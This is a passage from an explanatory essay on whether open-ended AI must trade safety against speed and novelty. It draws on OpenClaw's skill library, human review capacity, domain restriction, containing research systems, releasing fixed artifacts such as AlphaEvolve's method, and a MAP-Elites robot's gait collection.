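Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended AI faces an unavoidable trade-off between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two makes the third worse. Their main example is OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days. Its public library grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit of the library found 512 vulnerabilities. OpenClaw's growth outpaced its safety work, but this doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

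The trade-off seems to depend on how much checking people can do. Suppose an engineer has 40 hours a week to review changes to the airline's software, and a familiar change takes her one hour while a novel one takes eight. She can check 40 familiar changes or five novel ones. If the model produces ten novel changes a week, she has to check them less carefully or let them pile up. A tool that halves her checking time would let her review all ten properly, so speed could double with no loss of novelty or safety. Lean had this effect on the Riemann proof, but most other work has no checker that reliable.

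The cost of restriction also depends on the task. The table gives a rough judgement for four of them.

| Task | Features it needs | Features it can probably do without |
|---|---|---|
| Rebooking passengers | live flight data | the other six |
| Proving a theorem that people have chosen | combining steps, saved results, long running time | continued learning, other agents, self-set tasks, the web |
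| Managing someone's email | memory, outside data, contact with people | running code, self-set tasks, long unattended runs |
| Running a research programme | nearly all of them | possibly continued learning |

For narrow jobs, restriction may save money. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* reports that companies often limit agents to one domain to make them cheaper and more reliable. A theorem prover stays almost as useful if its developer seals it off and lets out only proofs that pass a checker. It can keep inventing inside, although the developer can't control what people do with its theorems. Restriction does the most harm in research, where a useful result may take a very long search. According to Sheth and colleagues, FunSearch, a system that evolves programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins. A limit of 10,000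 iterations would have stopped it 1% of the way through.

Sheth and colleagues would vary the balance by application, allowing more exploration in art and games, where mistakes matter less, and requiring slower, more conservative exploration in drug discovery and medical diagnosis. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that could help people build weapons. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists study and share, and progress suffers. Ecoffet and colleagues don't say where between these extremes a developer should settle.

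A developer might avoid part of this choice by keeping the research open-ended but releasing only fixed products of it. For example, anyone can use AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices without running AlphaEvolve, and the method won't change. The research system still needs containment, and this approach suits only jobs that a finished artifact can do. An airline could deploy a rebooking program designed by an open-ended system, but the program couldn't handle problems that its design didn't cover.

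A six-legged robot described by Lehman and colleagues retains some ability to adapt. Its designers first used MAP-Elites in a simulator to collect many ways of walking, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Dividing this measure into five ranges for each foot would give a grid of 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. When the real robot broke a leg, it used this collection to find a way to walk in under two minutes.

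If a robot may use only the gaits in its collection, its engineers have a complete list of its gaits before it takes a step, and they can delete any they dislike. Searching for gaits gives them a better list than they could write by reasoning alone. The designers assumed the search would find no gait in which the feet never touch the ground, but it found one in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. Engineers still can't determine the outcomes from the list alone, because a gait that is harmless on a flat floor could send a damaged robot down the stairs.
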